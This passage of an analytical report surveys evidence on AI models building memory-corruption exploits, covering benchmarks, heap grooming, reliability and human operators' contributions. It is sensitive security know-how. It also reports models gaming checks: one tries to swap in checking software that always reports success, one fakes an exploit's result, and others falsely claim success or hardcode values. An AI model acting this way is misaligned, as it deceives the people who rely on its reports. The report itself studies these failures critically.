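Encouragement can therefore help a model use abilities it already has, but it did little for the final stages. An expert can give more specific help. The rsync colleague, for example, identified the design Claude should use by telling it to follow the article. ExploitBench has no runs with that kind of help.

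### Models released since mid-2026

Newer models have largely closed the gap that ExploitBench found in May. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% for the model, tested without production safeguards. It lists 78.5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Anthropic's Opus 5. Anthropic's table, as quoted by the security vendor FireCompass, lists 78% for Mythos 5, 40% for Opus 4.8 and 34% for GPT-5.5.

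Epoch AI explains that the public leaderboard's percentages are the average share of the 16 abilities that a model demonstrates, not the share of bugs it fully exploits. A model that demonstrated every ability except the two in the top tier would score 87.5% without finishing an exploit. A score of 78% is therefore hard to interpret, but a score of 100% requires code execution on every bug.

Those bugs had been public for some time, and the model might have seen solutions in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a new test the company built for this reason, using 20 serious V8 bugs disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. OpenAI describes these results in terms of code execution, so Astra probably completed an average of about eight of the 20 exploits per attempt. Astra also found and used two previously unknown bugs during the test, so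 some of its successes may not have relied solely on the patched bugs.

Astra's lower score on recent bugs suggests that the perfect score overstates how well it would do on a new bug. Training on old solutions could explain the difference, but the newer bugs may also be harder. Even so, Astra built about eight full exploits against current V8, far beyond what any public model managed in May.

ExploitGym scores have also risen. OpenAI reports 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 13.4% for GPT-5.5 in Wang and colleagues' two-hour runs, though OpenAI's runs may have had different limits. In November, OpenAI's specialised GPT-6 Cyber reached 48.5%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

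Outside testing shows a large but less complete improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used real software and hardware without planted bugs, and some tasks also required finding the vulnerability. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

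Some new models also remain better at finding crashes than at turning them into exploits. When it released Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic reported that the model had improved at finding vulnerabilities but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

Most customers couldn't use these abilities in full. Astra's public version refuses to write proofs of concept, and OpenAI initially limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's normal filters back on for GPT-5.5, they blocked every attempt made with the standard prompt. The scores show what a model can do for its developer or a trusted user, and a beginner with an ordinary subscription would get much less help.

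### What an operator could hand over

All these tests measure AI working alone, so they show what an operator could delegate, not how much faster a person became.

Suppose an expert would need 45 hours for the leak and heap grooming in the hypothetical 100-hour exploit. The expert first spends five hours directing an agent on this part and checking its result, then does all 45 hours by hand if the agent fails. With a 57% chance of success, as Mythos had with its Firefox crashes, the expected time for this part is about 24 hours, and the whole exploit takes 79 hours instead of 100. With Opus 4.8's 18% chance, the expected time for this part is about 42 hours, a saving of only three hours. Below 11%, delegating takes longer on average than doing the work by hand.

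Even the larger saving is probably too optimistic, because the bugs an agent can exploit may be the ones that would have taken the expert less than 45 hours. But the calculation assumes that failed runs save no time. Opus 4.8's Windows failures included a leak and arbitrary read and write, which an expert might be able to quickly turn into a working exploit. The AI-only results count these failures as zero. A beginner given the same unfinished pieces might not recognise them.

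Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities. Developing that many by hand would be hard, but the result doesn't measure how much the AI helped, because there is no record of how many hours the researchers worked.

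## Arranging the heap and making exploits reliable

Heap grooming is harder to hand to an agent than reading code or producing a crash, because neither the agent nor its operator can easily see whether it is working. A debugger shows which slots the allocator chose on the exploit writer's own machine, but on someone else's server the writer has to infer the layout from how the program behaves.

Small changes can also spoil a layout. If an earlier connection left a slot empty, the allocator may put the target object there instead of beside the buffer that overflows, and the overflow will damage something else. The program may run normally for a while and then crash in unrelated code, so the crash report contains little information about the misplaced object.

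### Damage that doesn't show

*Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?* (Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama, 2026) tested two agents working alone, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3, on 28 recent pwn challenges. Each agent had three one-hour attempts at each challenge.

| Type of challenge | Number | Claude Code solved | Codex solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs, heap exploitation | 7 | 0 | 2 |
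| Ordinary programs, other bugs | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Operating system kernels | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| JavaScript engines | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Escapes from a virtual machine | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both agents did much worse on heap challenges than on the other ordinary programs. For either agent, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. Both agents triggered the bug in six of the seven heap challenges, so finding it wasn't the problem. Codex then built a primitive in four of them and Claude Code in none.

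In one challenge, part of the program overwrote freed memory with encrypted data. Claude Code triggered the bug correctly, but the encrypted data had already corrupted the allocator's records, so every later step failed. The agent didn't recognise the cause and kept retrying the same approach.

Doubling the time limit raised the totals to 16 for Claude Code and 23 for Codex, although the hardest heap challenges remained unsolved. Fujiwara and colleagues also gave each agent the logs of its own failed attempts at eight of the hardest challenges, and the success rate per attempt rose from 2% to 26%. Failed attempts evidently contain useful information that the agents didn't use the first time.

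### Three steps at 80%

A heap layout that works once may still fail too often to be useful. If an exploit has to place an object, leak an address and reuse a freed slot, and each step works 80% of the time, all three succeed about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512).

| Each step works | Three steps all work | Six steps all work |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 26% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% |
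| 99% | 97% | 94% |

This multiplication assumes that the steps fail independently. On a real heap, one stray empty slot might spoil two steps at once. The whole exploit would work 80% of the time if the same runs failed at every step, but only 40% of the time if the failures never overlapped. Exploit writers therefore have to test the whole exploit as well as its parts.

Retrying helps if a failed attempt leaves the target running and its heap usable. Two independent attempts would raise the 51% success rate to 76%, and three to 88%. A kernel exploit often gets only one attempt, because a mistake can crash the whole machine.

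Measuring an exploit's reliability also takes many trials. An exploit that works 74% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so ten successes don't prove much. Telling an 80% reliable version from a 90% reliable one takes about 200 runs of each. An agent can do those runs overnight, which saves real labour even if a person designed the layout.

### A week on a mail server

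An experienced exploit writer struggled for days with a hidden memory layout, even with AI help. Kirschbaum and Luksenberg (2026), in *Dead.Letter (CVE-2026-45185) How XBOW found an unauthenticated RCE on Exim*, describe a race held by XBOW, which sells automated security testing and was trying out a product in development. XBOW had found a use-after-free in Exim, a widely used mail server, and had seven days before the bug became public. One of the two, who had written exploits professionally for almost ten years, worked with an AI assistant. His colleagues ran XBOW's own system, in which the model worked alone but started on easier versions of the target.

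The bug wrote a single character into freed memory. XBOW's system turned this into a working exploit soon after the first day, with address randomisation off. A few days later it succeeded with randomisation on but the main program still at a fixed address. It never obtained a leak against the production build, which randomises that address too.

The expert spent three or four days trying to produce the heap layout he wanted, but small objects beside the freed buffer stayed in memory and prevented it. He also worried that activity before his connection had left empty slots he couldn't see, and that a layout that worked in his tests would therefore fail on another server.

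One cause was his test system. He had asked the AI to install Exim without specifying the version, and it had downloaded the newest one. The target's version allocated the important buffer at a different point, so the buffer's neighbours on the heap differed from the ones he had been arranging.

The AI was much more useful on narrower requests. It collected his methods of allocating memory into one script. To fill the stray empty slots, he asked for a mail command that would use up memory and never free it, and the AI found one in under ten minutes, after a couple of invalid suggestions. Once the test system was right, he gave the AI the script and a drawing of the layout he wanted, and it produced that layout within minutes. He then told it to find a leak by any method, and it obtained a stack address from the production build. He ran out of time at that point, so neither he nor the AI finished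 an exploit.

Kirschbaum and Luksenberg conclude that AI alone isn't ready to write exploits for real-world software. One bug is weak evidence for that, and the expert didn't know how his colleagues had instructed their system. The race does show a useful way to divide the work, with the expert deciding what the heap should look like and the model working out how to get there. However, the expert also lost time on the AI-built test system. He wondered whether working with a debugger in the old way would have been simpler, but nobody timed him doing that.

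### The layout in Oh's browser exploit

Oh reports the opposite division of labour in his March 2026 account of working with Claude on browser exploits. Claude designed the heap layout, placing a small array next to the object the bug corrupted so the exploit could use the array to read a large stretch of memory quickly. It also planned the search through that memory for recognisable structures, which defeated address randomisation.

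Timing also mattered because the bug could be exploited only after the browser's compiler had optimised the relevant code. The exploit therefore had to run each function many times first. Claude designed this warm-up, which makes up most of the exploit's code. It calls each function more than 200,000 times and pauses to let the browser finish its background work.

Oh chose what Claude should examine. He credits Claude with designing the heap layout, the memory search and the warm-up, but he spent weeks fixing and adjusting them. Both claims can be true, because a model can propose a layout in minutes that then takes weeks to get working. Oh doesn't say how long the work would have taken without Claude, or how often the finished exploit worked.

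He had already found several memory-corruption bugs in Apple software with AI help. He thinks Claude used the same techniques in his work and in Anthropic's test because few strategies work against browsers. If so, Claude may have adapted a familiar layout instead of inventing one.

### Tuning a layout and inventing one

The clearest example of adapting a heap layout is Calif's *Learning to Jailbreak an iPhone with Claude (Part 1)*. The author started with the first stage of Coruna, a commercial spyware kit that had leaked in full. This stage exploits a missing check in Safari's JavaScript engine to gain arbitrary read and write in twelve steps. Its timing suits iPhones, so it fails almost every time on a Mac. Claude adjusted the timing, the number of repetitions and the sizes used to groom the heap until the exploit worked reliably on a Mac. Calif doesn't report the number of runs.

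Tuning suits an agent because the existing exploit shows which numbers to vary, and the success rate shows whether a change helped. If an adjustment raises successes from one in 100 to ten in 100, the agent can continue in that direction. Inventing a layout requires choosing a target object, finding actions that create and free it, and putting them in an order that works. Until all of those choices are right, every attempt may end in the same crash.

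The author wanted to learn how a professional exploit worked, and spent 40 to 80 hours preparing the first part, mostly by asking Claude questions, so this figure doesn't measure how long the tuning took. When an explanation didn't help, Claude started the debugger or wrote a script to measure what was happening. Claude also made enough mistakes that the author had to check its answers, and the author says much of the learning came from this checking. The author warns that parts of the write-up are almost certainly wrong in ways that neither of them noticed.

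STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026) describes using AI to quickly finish and improve a Linux kernel exploit for a hacking contest, instead of understanding every part from the ground up. Someone who works this way may save time but have more trouble when a heap layout fails on another machine.

Claude also wrote an exploit for the Safari bug without Coruna as a reference, and it used a different approach. That would be a better test of invention, but Calif left the details for a later post.

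In one CTF player's account, AI did part of the work of inventing an exploit by choosing the target object. The challenge, described in juhyun167 (2026), in *[DawgCTF 2026] Warmth*, was a heap overflow in the kernel of OmniOS, a Unix-descended operating system the player had never studied. The player knew from Linux what makes an object useful to an attacker and gave Claude Code a list of requirements. Within five minutes, Claude Code found a suitable object and the requests that create and use it. The player thought this search would have been almost impossible by hand in the time available.

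Most of that task was reading source code. OmniOS also made the rest unusually easy, because it reveals a kernel heap address to ordinary users and allows code to run from the heap. The finished exploit gained full control of the machine, but according to comments in its code, the kernel will crash when the attacker's shell closes. A CTF player has the hidden string by then, but an attacker on a real server would lose access and alert the owner.

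### Forty exploits for QuickJS

Sean Heelan, who led the 2018 work on automatic heap layout, tested invention more directly. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), he describes giving agents built on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a previously unknown use-after-free in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. The agents received a bug report, a proof of concept and ordinary debugging tools, but no advice on exploit techniques. Together they produced more than 40 working exploits, all with address randomisation on.

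His technical write-up, *Anamnesis*, gives the results.

| Task | GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start a shell, under four increasingly strict sets of mitigations | Solved all four | Solved all four |
| Write a file, with more mitigations and no way to start a shell | Solved in 1 of 4 runs | Not run |
| Adapt existing exploits to take instructions from a server | Solved in 9 minutes | Solved in 26 minutes |
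| Make those exploits work without built-in distances between addresses | Solved | Failed in 10 runs |

Heelan normally ran ten agents per model, but he doesn't say what share succeeded on the first four tasks. On the last three tasks, he stopped once any of a model's agents had succeeded. The "1 of 4" may understate GPT-5.2's success rate, because the other three runs might have succeeded with more time.

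Most tasks took less than an hour, and a full-length Opus run of 30 million tokens cost about $30. The successful run on the file-writing task took just over three hours and cost about $50, or about $150 including the runs alongside it. Changing a working exploit isn't always easy. In the last task, Opus 4.5 had several finished exploits to start from but couldn't make one that worked across different builds of QuickJS.

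Heelan lists an unknown starting heap among the constraints he set for some runs. Neither his post nor *Anamnesis* gives a separate success rate for those runs, so we can't tell from the experiment how much harder that constraint made the work.

The agents groomed the heap by choosing allocation sizes so that the object they wanted would take a freed slot, and by placing other allocations nearby to control where the allocator moved things. They had much more control in QuickJS than XBOW's expert had in Exim, because an exploit written in JavaScript can allocate and free memory almost at will just before it triggers the bug, while the expert had to work through mail commands with side effects. Heelan notes that QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the engines in Chrome and Firefox.

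He concludes that the number of tokens an organisation can afford may soon limit its exploit writing more than the number of hackers it employs. He reasons that an agent can search for an exploit on its own copy of the target and check each attempt with an automatic test. But the test has to be secure. In one run, GPT-5.2 tried to replace part of the checking software with a version that always reported success.

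This argument is strongest for building the first working exploit. It applies less well to making that exploit reliable on a stranger's machine, where the heap may differ from every copy the agent tested. Heelan acknowledges the general problem when he writes that some of the search in a real break-in has to happen on the target, where one wrong action can end the attempt.

### Whether the failures are out of date

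Since Fujiwara and colleagues ran their tests, stronger models have groomed heaps in much harder targets. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview chained four vulnerabilities into a browser exploit that included a complex heap spray. A heap spray fills memory with many copies of the same data so that one is likely to be where the exploit needs it.

Pedhapati gives a more detailed case from July 2026 in *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*. He is a co-founder of Hacktron, a security company that works with OpenAI. He asked three systems to build an exploit for a recent version of Chrome from bugs that its developers had already fixed. GPT-5.6 Sol, on its Ultra setting, succeeded in three days for $1,596.89. He describes the help he gave it as limited nudges.

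The model groomed the heap at least twice. It surrounded a marker with browser objects to obtain addresses, and later placed data it chose in a freed slot. It also included a test value that would change only if the freed slot had been reused as planned. This check made it possible to distinguish a failed layout from a mistake in a later step, a distinction Claude Code had missed in the CTF challenge. Pedhapati doesn't report how often the finished exploit works.

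GPT-5.6 Sol on its Medium setting and xAI's Grok 4.5 did much worse. Both obtained leaks, but neither gained arbitrary read and write outside the V8 sandbox before Pedhapati stopped them. Sol Medium kept returning to approaches that had already failed, as Claude Code had done, so exploit writers can still run into this problem with a current model if they use a cheaper setting.

Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights, also had trouble with reliability in the summer of 2026. *Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026) describes an agent that used the model to work on a known bug in Apple's kernel for five days. The agent obtained an arbitrary write and worked out the kernel's randomised addresses, but the write meant to give it full control made the system unstable. Suiche published the post, but the agent wrote it, so these results are self-reported.

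The one-hour failures of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 are therefore a poor guide to what the best models can do now, though they probably still show roughly what someone gets from a weaker model on a small budget. The Exim case may stay relevant longer, because much of the trouble came from missing information about the target. A stronger model might need less help filling the stray empty slots, but it would still have to test its layout on the right version of Exim.

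## What the human operator still contributes

In the Exim race, AI produced the right heap layout within minutes, but only after the expert had fixed a test system running the wrong version. Accounts of exploit work with agents include many cases like this, where a person saves days by making a decision, without writing any code. The operator may choose the bug, supply the tools, notice that the agent is repeating itself without progress, make it check a guess, reject a false claim of success, or decide to stop. Some of these jobs require years of experience with exploits, but others mostly require patience.

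### Twenty hours with Claude

Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026) is unusual in reporting the operator's hours. In April, three months before he ran the GPT-5.6 test, Pedhapati asked Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit the version of Chrome built into the chat program Discord. That version was nine major releases out of date. The work took a week, 22 sessions and $2,283 in model fees, plus about 20 hours of his own time. The finished exploit let a web page open the calculator program when loaded in a test copy of the same Chrome version. An attack on Discord itself would have needed another flaw to deliver the page.

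The operator says he never touched the debugger and taught Claude nothing about exploitation, and he calls his own job "purely operational". But choosing the bugs took more expertise than that suggests. He first told Claude to read through V8's security fixes and pick an easy one. This search used most of the tokens, and Claude tried 27 approaches that failed. He eventually chose the bug himself, and it was one Claude had already looked at without realising that it was among the easier ones.

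Claude then spent a day building the first read and write primitive. It had only the patch to work from, because nobody had published an exploit for this bug. The operator also chose the second bug, which let the exploit escape the V8 sandbox. Chrome's developers had already disclosed that bug, and Claude based its escape on a technique from a public bug report. The case is therefore better evidence that Claude could build a first primitive than that it could invent an escape.

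Much of the operator's supervision consisted of telling Claude to read the code and use the debugger, because it guessed at memory layouts instead of measuring them. In long sessions, Claude also forgot what it had already tried. At one point it couldn't exploit the bug, so it switched on a setting that lets a page start programs directly and opened the calculator that way. Anyone who checked only whether the calculator appeared would have counted this as a success.

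The finished write-up, which Claude wrote, still contains a less obvious example. One step tests whether the bug is active. While explaining it, Claude works out that the test may pass whether or not the bug is active, then argues that this is intentional. Later steps did confirm that the bug was active, so the weak test did no harm here.

The operator was most frustrated when Claude got stuck on something he didn't understand either. He had to learn that part of the problem before he could help, which Hacktron lists among the most time-consuming parts of the job. A beginner would have to do this far more often. This operator had already found ways to run code through Discord and VS Code and had presented research on such programs at Black Hat, according to his Hacktron profile page, *Mohan Pedhapati*.

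He also decided when to stop. Most of the other programs on his machine that contain an outdated Chrome keep its outer sandbox on, so attacking them would have required a third bug. He thought that was possible in theory but had run out of patience with Claude.

### Twice as fast or six times

Hacktron says an exploit like this would normally take weeks of focused human effort. Nobody timed that work, so the estimated speed-up depends on how many weeks one assumes. The table covers one to three 40-hour weeks.

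| Assumed unaided time (hours) | Human time with AI (hours) | Speed-up in human hours | Hours saved | Model fees per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 2 | 20 | $114 |
| 60 | 20 | 3 | 40 | $57 |
| 80 | 20 | 4 | 60 | $38 |
| 120 | 20 | 6 | 100 | $23 |

Hacktron's figures are consistent with a speed-up of either 2 or 6. If this job had the same mix of stages as the hypothetical 100-hour exploit, a speed-up of 2 could come entirely from the work around the primitive, but a speed-up of 6 would also require faster work on the primitive itself.

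Elapsed time improved less. The job took a week, so it was no faster than a full-time expert who needed 40 hours, and three times as fast as one who needed 120. The figure of 20 hours of human work is also approximate. If the true figure was 30, the speed-up in human hours falls to between 1.3 and 4 times.

Even 40 hours might overestimate the time this operator would have needed without AI. He already knew how to exploit another bug in the same version of Chrome, which Claude couldn't exploit, and his team had built exploits for Discord in 2022. He could have started with the bug he knew. The right baseline is therefore the time he would have needed to build any working exploit for that version, which may be less than the time needed for the two bugs Claude used.

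He values his own effort at $4,000, or $200 an hour, which brings the total cost to $6,283. At that rate, $6,283 would pay for about 31 hours of unaided work, so AI made the exploit cheaper if he would have needed longer than that on his own.

### Less steering, but nobody counted the hours

Jaiswal, a colleague at Hacktron, built a second exploit in less time. *Breaking into PostHog* describes his attack on an analytics company whose servers took screenshots of web pages using an outdated version of Chrome with its outer sandbox turned off. About 36 hours after he began working with Claude, he had a command line on one of the company's live servers.

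Opus 4.6 built an exploit that worked in his lab but failed on the real server, where an important structure was in a different place in memory. He switched to Opus 4.8 when Anthropic released it during his work, and the new model obtained the missing leak after "plenty of back-and-forth". He found it better organised than Opus 4.6 and less likely to cheat.

This doesn't show that the operator's work had shrunk. Jaiswal doesn't say how many of the 36 hours he worked, and if it was more than 20, he spent more time than his colleague had in April. He also started from his colleague's published account and used a closely related bug to escape the V8 sandbox. The leak that failed on the live server needed more steering, which a lab-only test would not have revealed.

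Jaiswal then gave the same exploit to other models and recorded where they needed hints. Grok 4.5 finished in his lab in under two hours without any. The three models with downloadable weights did worse, and none of them obtained the last leak even with hints. Kimi 2.7 reported its failures accurately. GLM 5.2 hardcoded addresses that the exploit should have computed at runtime. DeepSeek v4 Pro kept reporting that it had escaped the V8 sandbox when it hadn't, even after Jaiswal gave it a proof of concept for that step. An expert could tell that these reports were false, but a beginner might have spent days building on them.

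The July experiment provides better evidence of reduced effort. GPT-5.6 Sol, on its Ultra setting, attacked a much newer version of Chrome with far less help. It used 2.1 billion tokens, close to the 2.3 billion used in April, and cost 30% less. In April, Pedhapati had listed six problems with Claude, including guessing, cheating, forgetting and failing to recover from dead ends. He reports that most of them didn't appear in July.

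Sol Ultra handed much of the investigation to 74 sub-agents, copies of the model working on separate questions. It had to compress its working notes repeatedly, discarding on average over 90% of the text each time, but it kept the details in files and continued where it had left off. It usually read the code and ran a small test before relying on a guess. When the evidence contradicted an idea, it generally tried another.

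The operator still had to decide when to stop the Grok 4.5 and Sol Medium runs. Grok's failure here, after its success in Jaiswal's lab, suggests that how much steering a model needs depends heavily on the target. Because "limited nudges" doesn't give a number of hours, the fall in human effort from April to July can't be expressed as a ratio.

### Seventeen teams, two teams and three teams

Competitions let researchers study many operators at once. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 2025 Cyber Security Awareness Week (CSAW) contest, where teams of up to three had ten days to solve 16 challenges using AI. Of the teams with valid entries, 17 prompted a model and ran the tools themselves, two built agents and left them to work alone, and three combined the two methods.

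Five of the challenges were pwn.

| Pwn challenge | Human-in-the-loop teams that solved it (of 17) | Agent teams (of 2) | Hybrid teams (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mooneys-bookstore | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| power-up | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The other three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average solve rate | 5% | 20% | 27% |

The bottom row has only ten solves in total, which is too few to show that an agent beats a person who uses a chatbot, or that an agent with a person beats both. If the hybrid teams had solved one fewer, their rate would also be 20%.

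A larger contest would reduce that uncertainty without fixing the main problem, which is that the teams chose their own way of working. Suppose AI made no difference, strong teams solved a quarter of the pwn challenges, and weaker teams solved a twentieth. If the strong teams preferred to build agents, the results would look much like the table. A team that can build a working agent in ten days probably has better programmers than one that can't, and would probably do better without AI too. Xi and colleagues also warn against reading the differences as an effect of autonomy.

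The contest also had no unaided teams, because its rules accepted a solution only if the logs showed that the team had found it with AI. We therefore can't tell whether the 5% reflects a gain, a loss or no change. The figures leave out 16 teams that took part but produced no valid solve, and the comparison would change again if most of those teams were using one method.

Xi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify 48 logged conversations from the human-in-the-loop teams, and two human reviewers agreed with its labels on 12 of the 15 they checked. In 29 conversations, which averaged fewer than two exchanges, the model led and the person mostly asked for the next step or the whole answer. The person and the model shared the reasoning in only seven, which averaged about ten exchanges. Participants checked the model's output in 19 of the 48 conversations and blindly retried in 26. The human in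 the loop therefore often did very little steering, so the 5% is weak evidence of what a careful operator could add.

The judges also had to look for false successes. In one entry for a cryptography challenge, the script performed several correct steps and then printed a hard-coded answer. The judges rejected the entry because they couldn't tell where the answer had come from. They also rejected a supposedly autonomous run in which a person had told the agent which weaknesses to exploit. Accepting that run would have meant crediting the agent with the most important human contribution.

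### People who pasted commands

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 41 participants in a 24-hour contest at William & Mary, an American university. The researchers recorded 2,299 messages between participants and a chat assistant. They also ran agents alone on the contest's 17 new challenges, using the same three Anthropic models that participants could use. The study had no comparison group working without AI.

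The contest had no pwn (binary exploitation) category. Its challenges covered cryptography, forensics, reverse engineering, website attacks, and a mix of coding, hardware and online research. Nothing in their descriptions points to memory corruption, so the study is evidence about how people direct AI, not how well they exploit memory bugs.

Most participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but during the contest they most often pasted in the whole challenge with a short request to solve it. Participants with more AI experience succeeded at 62% of the tasks whose outcome was known, compared with 27% for those with less. The best participants also told the assistant what they suspected and what they had already observed. Those who knew little about security gave it less information, and on harder challenges they tended to follow it when its approach was wrong.

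Participants rarely questioned the assistant's instructions. They rejected fewer than 1% of its commands, and half the time they returned the output within 23 seconds. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and thought many participants were serving as an interface between the AI and the computer.

An agent doesn't need that interface. The best of 12 combinations of agent and model, a private product running Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of 7,700 points for about $95, enough for second place among the human teams. Choosing the best of 12 slightly overstates how good it is. But Claude Code, which anyone could buy, scored 4,600 with the same model and would have tied for third. With the much older Haiku 3.5, no agent scored more than 1,100.

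Tang and colleagues conclude that poor prompting and missing context held people back more than the model did. The large gap between experienced and inexperienced users supports this, though the experienced users may also have been stronger in other ways. The comparison with the agents is less clear. The agents could install tools and run commands directly, while participants had to transfer each command to their own machine, and this must account for some of the difference. To isolate the effect of prompting, the study would have had to give participants the agents too.

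The study also includes a small test of what an expert adds. After the contest, the developers of the winning agent helped it solve two of the five challenges it had failed. This raised its score to 5,700, which would have won the contest. On one challenge, the agent had kept trying to open a program with a graphical window on a machine that had no display. A person told it to read the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested looking at more of the program.

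Those three interventions were noticing a loop, supplying a tool and choosing a direction, and they took little effort. But the developers knew which challenges had gone wrong, and nobody gave the agent the same extra attempts without help. In the pwn tests by Fujiwara and colleagues, agents did much better on a retry with only the logs of their earlier failures to help them.

### Checks planned in advance

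Most of these operators intervened after something had gone wrong. *From AI Agents to RCE* (Lair, 2026) describes a system with human checks planned from the start. Lair, who works at the security company Quarkslab, tried the system on FreeRDP, an open-source program for using another computer remotely.

The agents first map the code and look for suspicious paths through it. They then filter the candidates, write proofs of concept, and try to combine the bugs into an exploit. A researcher checks each important step and decides which leads deserve more time. In FreeRDP, this process found two vulnerabilities that an attacker could combine to run code on a victim's machine.

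Lair designed the system to conserve the researcher's attention, which he considers scarcer than findings. He cites curl, a widely used download tool, whose volunteer maintainers spent hours dismissing each plausible AI-written report. Partly because of such reports, the share of curl's security reports that proved to be real vulnerabilities fell from over 15% to under 5%.

Filtering out false reports saves researchers time. If an agent reports 100 possible bugs, five of them real, and a researcher needs an hour to check each report, the researcher spends 20 hours per real bug. If the agent first tests its own reports and discards 80 of the false ones, that falls to four hours. This works as long as the filter doesn't discard the real bugs, as Claude nearly did when it misjudged the Apple flaw.

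Lair also argues against leaving the whole job to the system. A researcher who gets only a conclusion has to redo the work to check it. If each stage produces something to inspect, the researcher can catch a mistake before the agents spend a day building on it.

Some of these checks can be automated. In a separate CSAW track for beginners, 18 teams built agents to solve easy pwn challenges. Xi and colleagues found that all 18 added measures to keep the agent from getting stuck, typically strict formats, loop detection and automatic retries. Fourteen added guardrails, such as requiring evidence before the agent could declare itself finished. These are simple versions of what Hacktron's operator did by hand in April. ExploitBench's automatic messages did something similar, though they helped little with the final stages.

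Three people working part-time with Claude, Codex and Gemini took about three months in 2026 to build the Chrome exploit described in Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I*. The exploit combined five vulnerabilities to get from a web page into Chrome's graphics process.

Claude and Codex did much of what exploit writers usually regard as the skilled work. According to Calif, they arranged the heap "with very little guidance". The team set a reliability target and tested the exploit against it. After a couple of weeks of intermittent tuning, the exploit worked nearly every time.

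The team had a leak that let them read memory in the graphics process, but the contents came back as the positions of shapes drawn on the screen, and nobody knew how to recover the original bytes. Claude suggested using Sterbenz's lemma, which describes when a computer can subtract two numbers without rounding error, and this made exact recovery possible.

People contributed most by deciding what information to give the models when looking for bugs, which Calif calls the decisive factor in finding them, and by supplying one missing idea. Claude had tried many ways to move part of the exploit from a test program into the real browser, and all of them had failed. It succeeded immediately after a four-word suggestion that only somebody who understood the exploit could have thought of.

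In Calif's case, people mostly made choices, checked the AI's work and occasionally helped it when it got stuck, and they did this at every stage. That doesn't fit the view that AI handles the routine stages while people find the leak and groom the heap. However, this is one team's account of its own work, and the Exim race went differently.

### Do beginners or skilled teams gain more?

Security researchers disagree about whether AI assistance benefits beginners or skilled teams more. In its April post, Hacktron predicts that any patient beginner with access to a model will eventually be able to exploit unpatched software, but it also argues that "the real force multiplier is the small, capable team".

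Beginners arguably gain more from AI assistance than experts do. If an agent builds an exploit, it gives someone who has never built one a new ability, but it only saves an expert time. RAND's trial and the NDSS experiment both found larger gains for novices than for skilled participants, although neither reported results for building memory-corruption exploits.

If the expert's main job in April was to stop the model from guessing and going in circles, and the July model did much less of either, the expert's advantage is also shrinking. Heelan's agents exploited QuickJS without any advice. In the William & Mary contest, Tang and colleagues found that 64% of the participants who knew little about security but had experience with AI earned middling or high scores.

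Lair describes a real campaign, starting in late December 2025, in which one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies by typing 1,088 instructions, from which AI produced 5,317 commands. Lair argues that defenders can no longer assume an attacker's own skill limits what they can do. But the campaign used known techniques, so it shows that one person could do more work with AI, not that a beginner could build a memory-corruption exploit.

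The case for skilled teams is that they are the ones who have finished exploits for hard targets. In October 2026, XBOW published a Chrome exploit that used three previously unknown vulnerabilities to run a program on Windows from a web page. IlSoftware.it's *Chrome violato in 6 giorni con l'AI* reports that XBOW's team built it in six days in August with agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, for about $40,000 in model fees. Google paid a $250,000 reward.

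XBOW estimates that the job would once have taken four specialists six to nine months. If four people also worked on it for all six days, the labour fell by a factor of 20 to 30, counting 20 working days to a month. But the unaided time is a guess by a company that sells AI security testing, and a different team size would change the ratio. Calif makes a similar but smaller claim for its own exploit, which it says would have taken a top firm six months to a year of full-time work.

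Playtech's *Un AI a ajutat cercetătorii să „spargă” Chrome în șase zile* reports that people on the XBOW team chose the targets, gave the agents context, checked their conclusions and decided which bugs to combine. XBOW's Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who also co-wrote the CSAW study, said the team used a good deal of human expertise and judgement.

Skilled people can also use AI to work on bugs that previously weren't worth their time. In a July post, PentesterLab (2026) discusses an attack on GitLab, a service for storing code, that combined two awkward memory-corruption bugs. An AI system had found the initial flaws, but turning them into an exploit still took substantial human work. PentesterLab suggests that AI makes it easier to persist with limited primitives that exploit writers would previously have abandoned.

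These cases come from the people most likely to publish, because companies write about their successes and a beginner who builds an exploit has good reasons to keep quiet. The absence of published beginners is therefore weaker evidence that beginners can't build exploits than it looks. The definition of a beginner also varies, and neither Calif nor Forescout describes someone starting from nothing. Calif's main bug finder had almost no background in browsers but was already a security researcher, and Forescout asked what AI could do for inexperienced attackers with "some familiarity" with finding and exploiting bugs.

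Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Suppose AI takes an expert from four exploits a year to 12, and a beginner from none to two. The expert gains eight exploits and the beginner only two, but the beginner can now do something that was impossible before. With ten experts and 1,000 beginners, the experts add 80 exploits a year. The beginners add 2,000 if they all succeed, but only 40 if one in 50 does.

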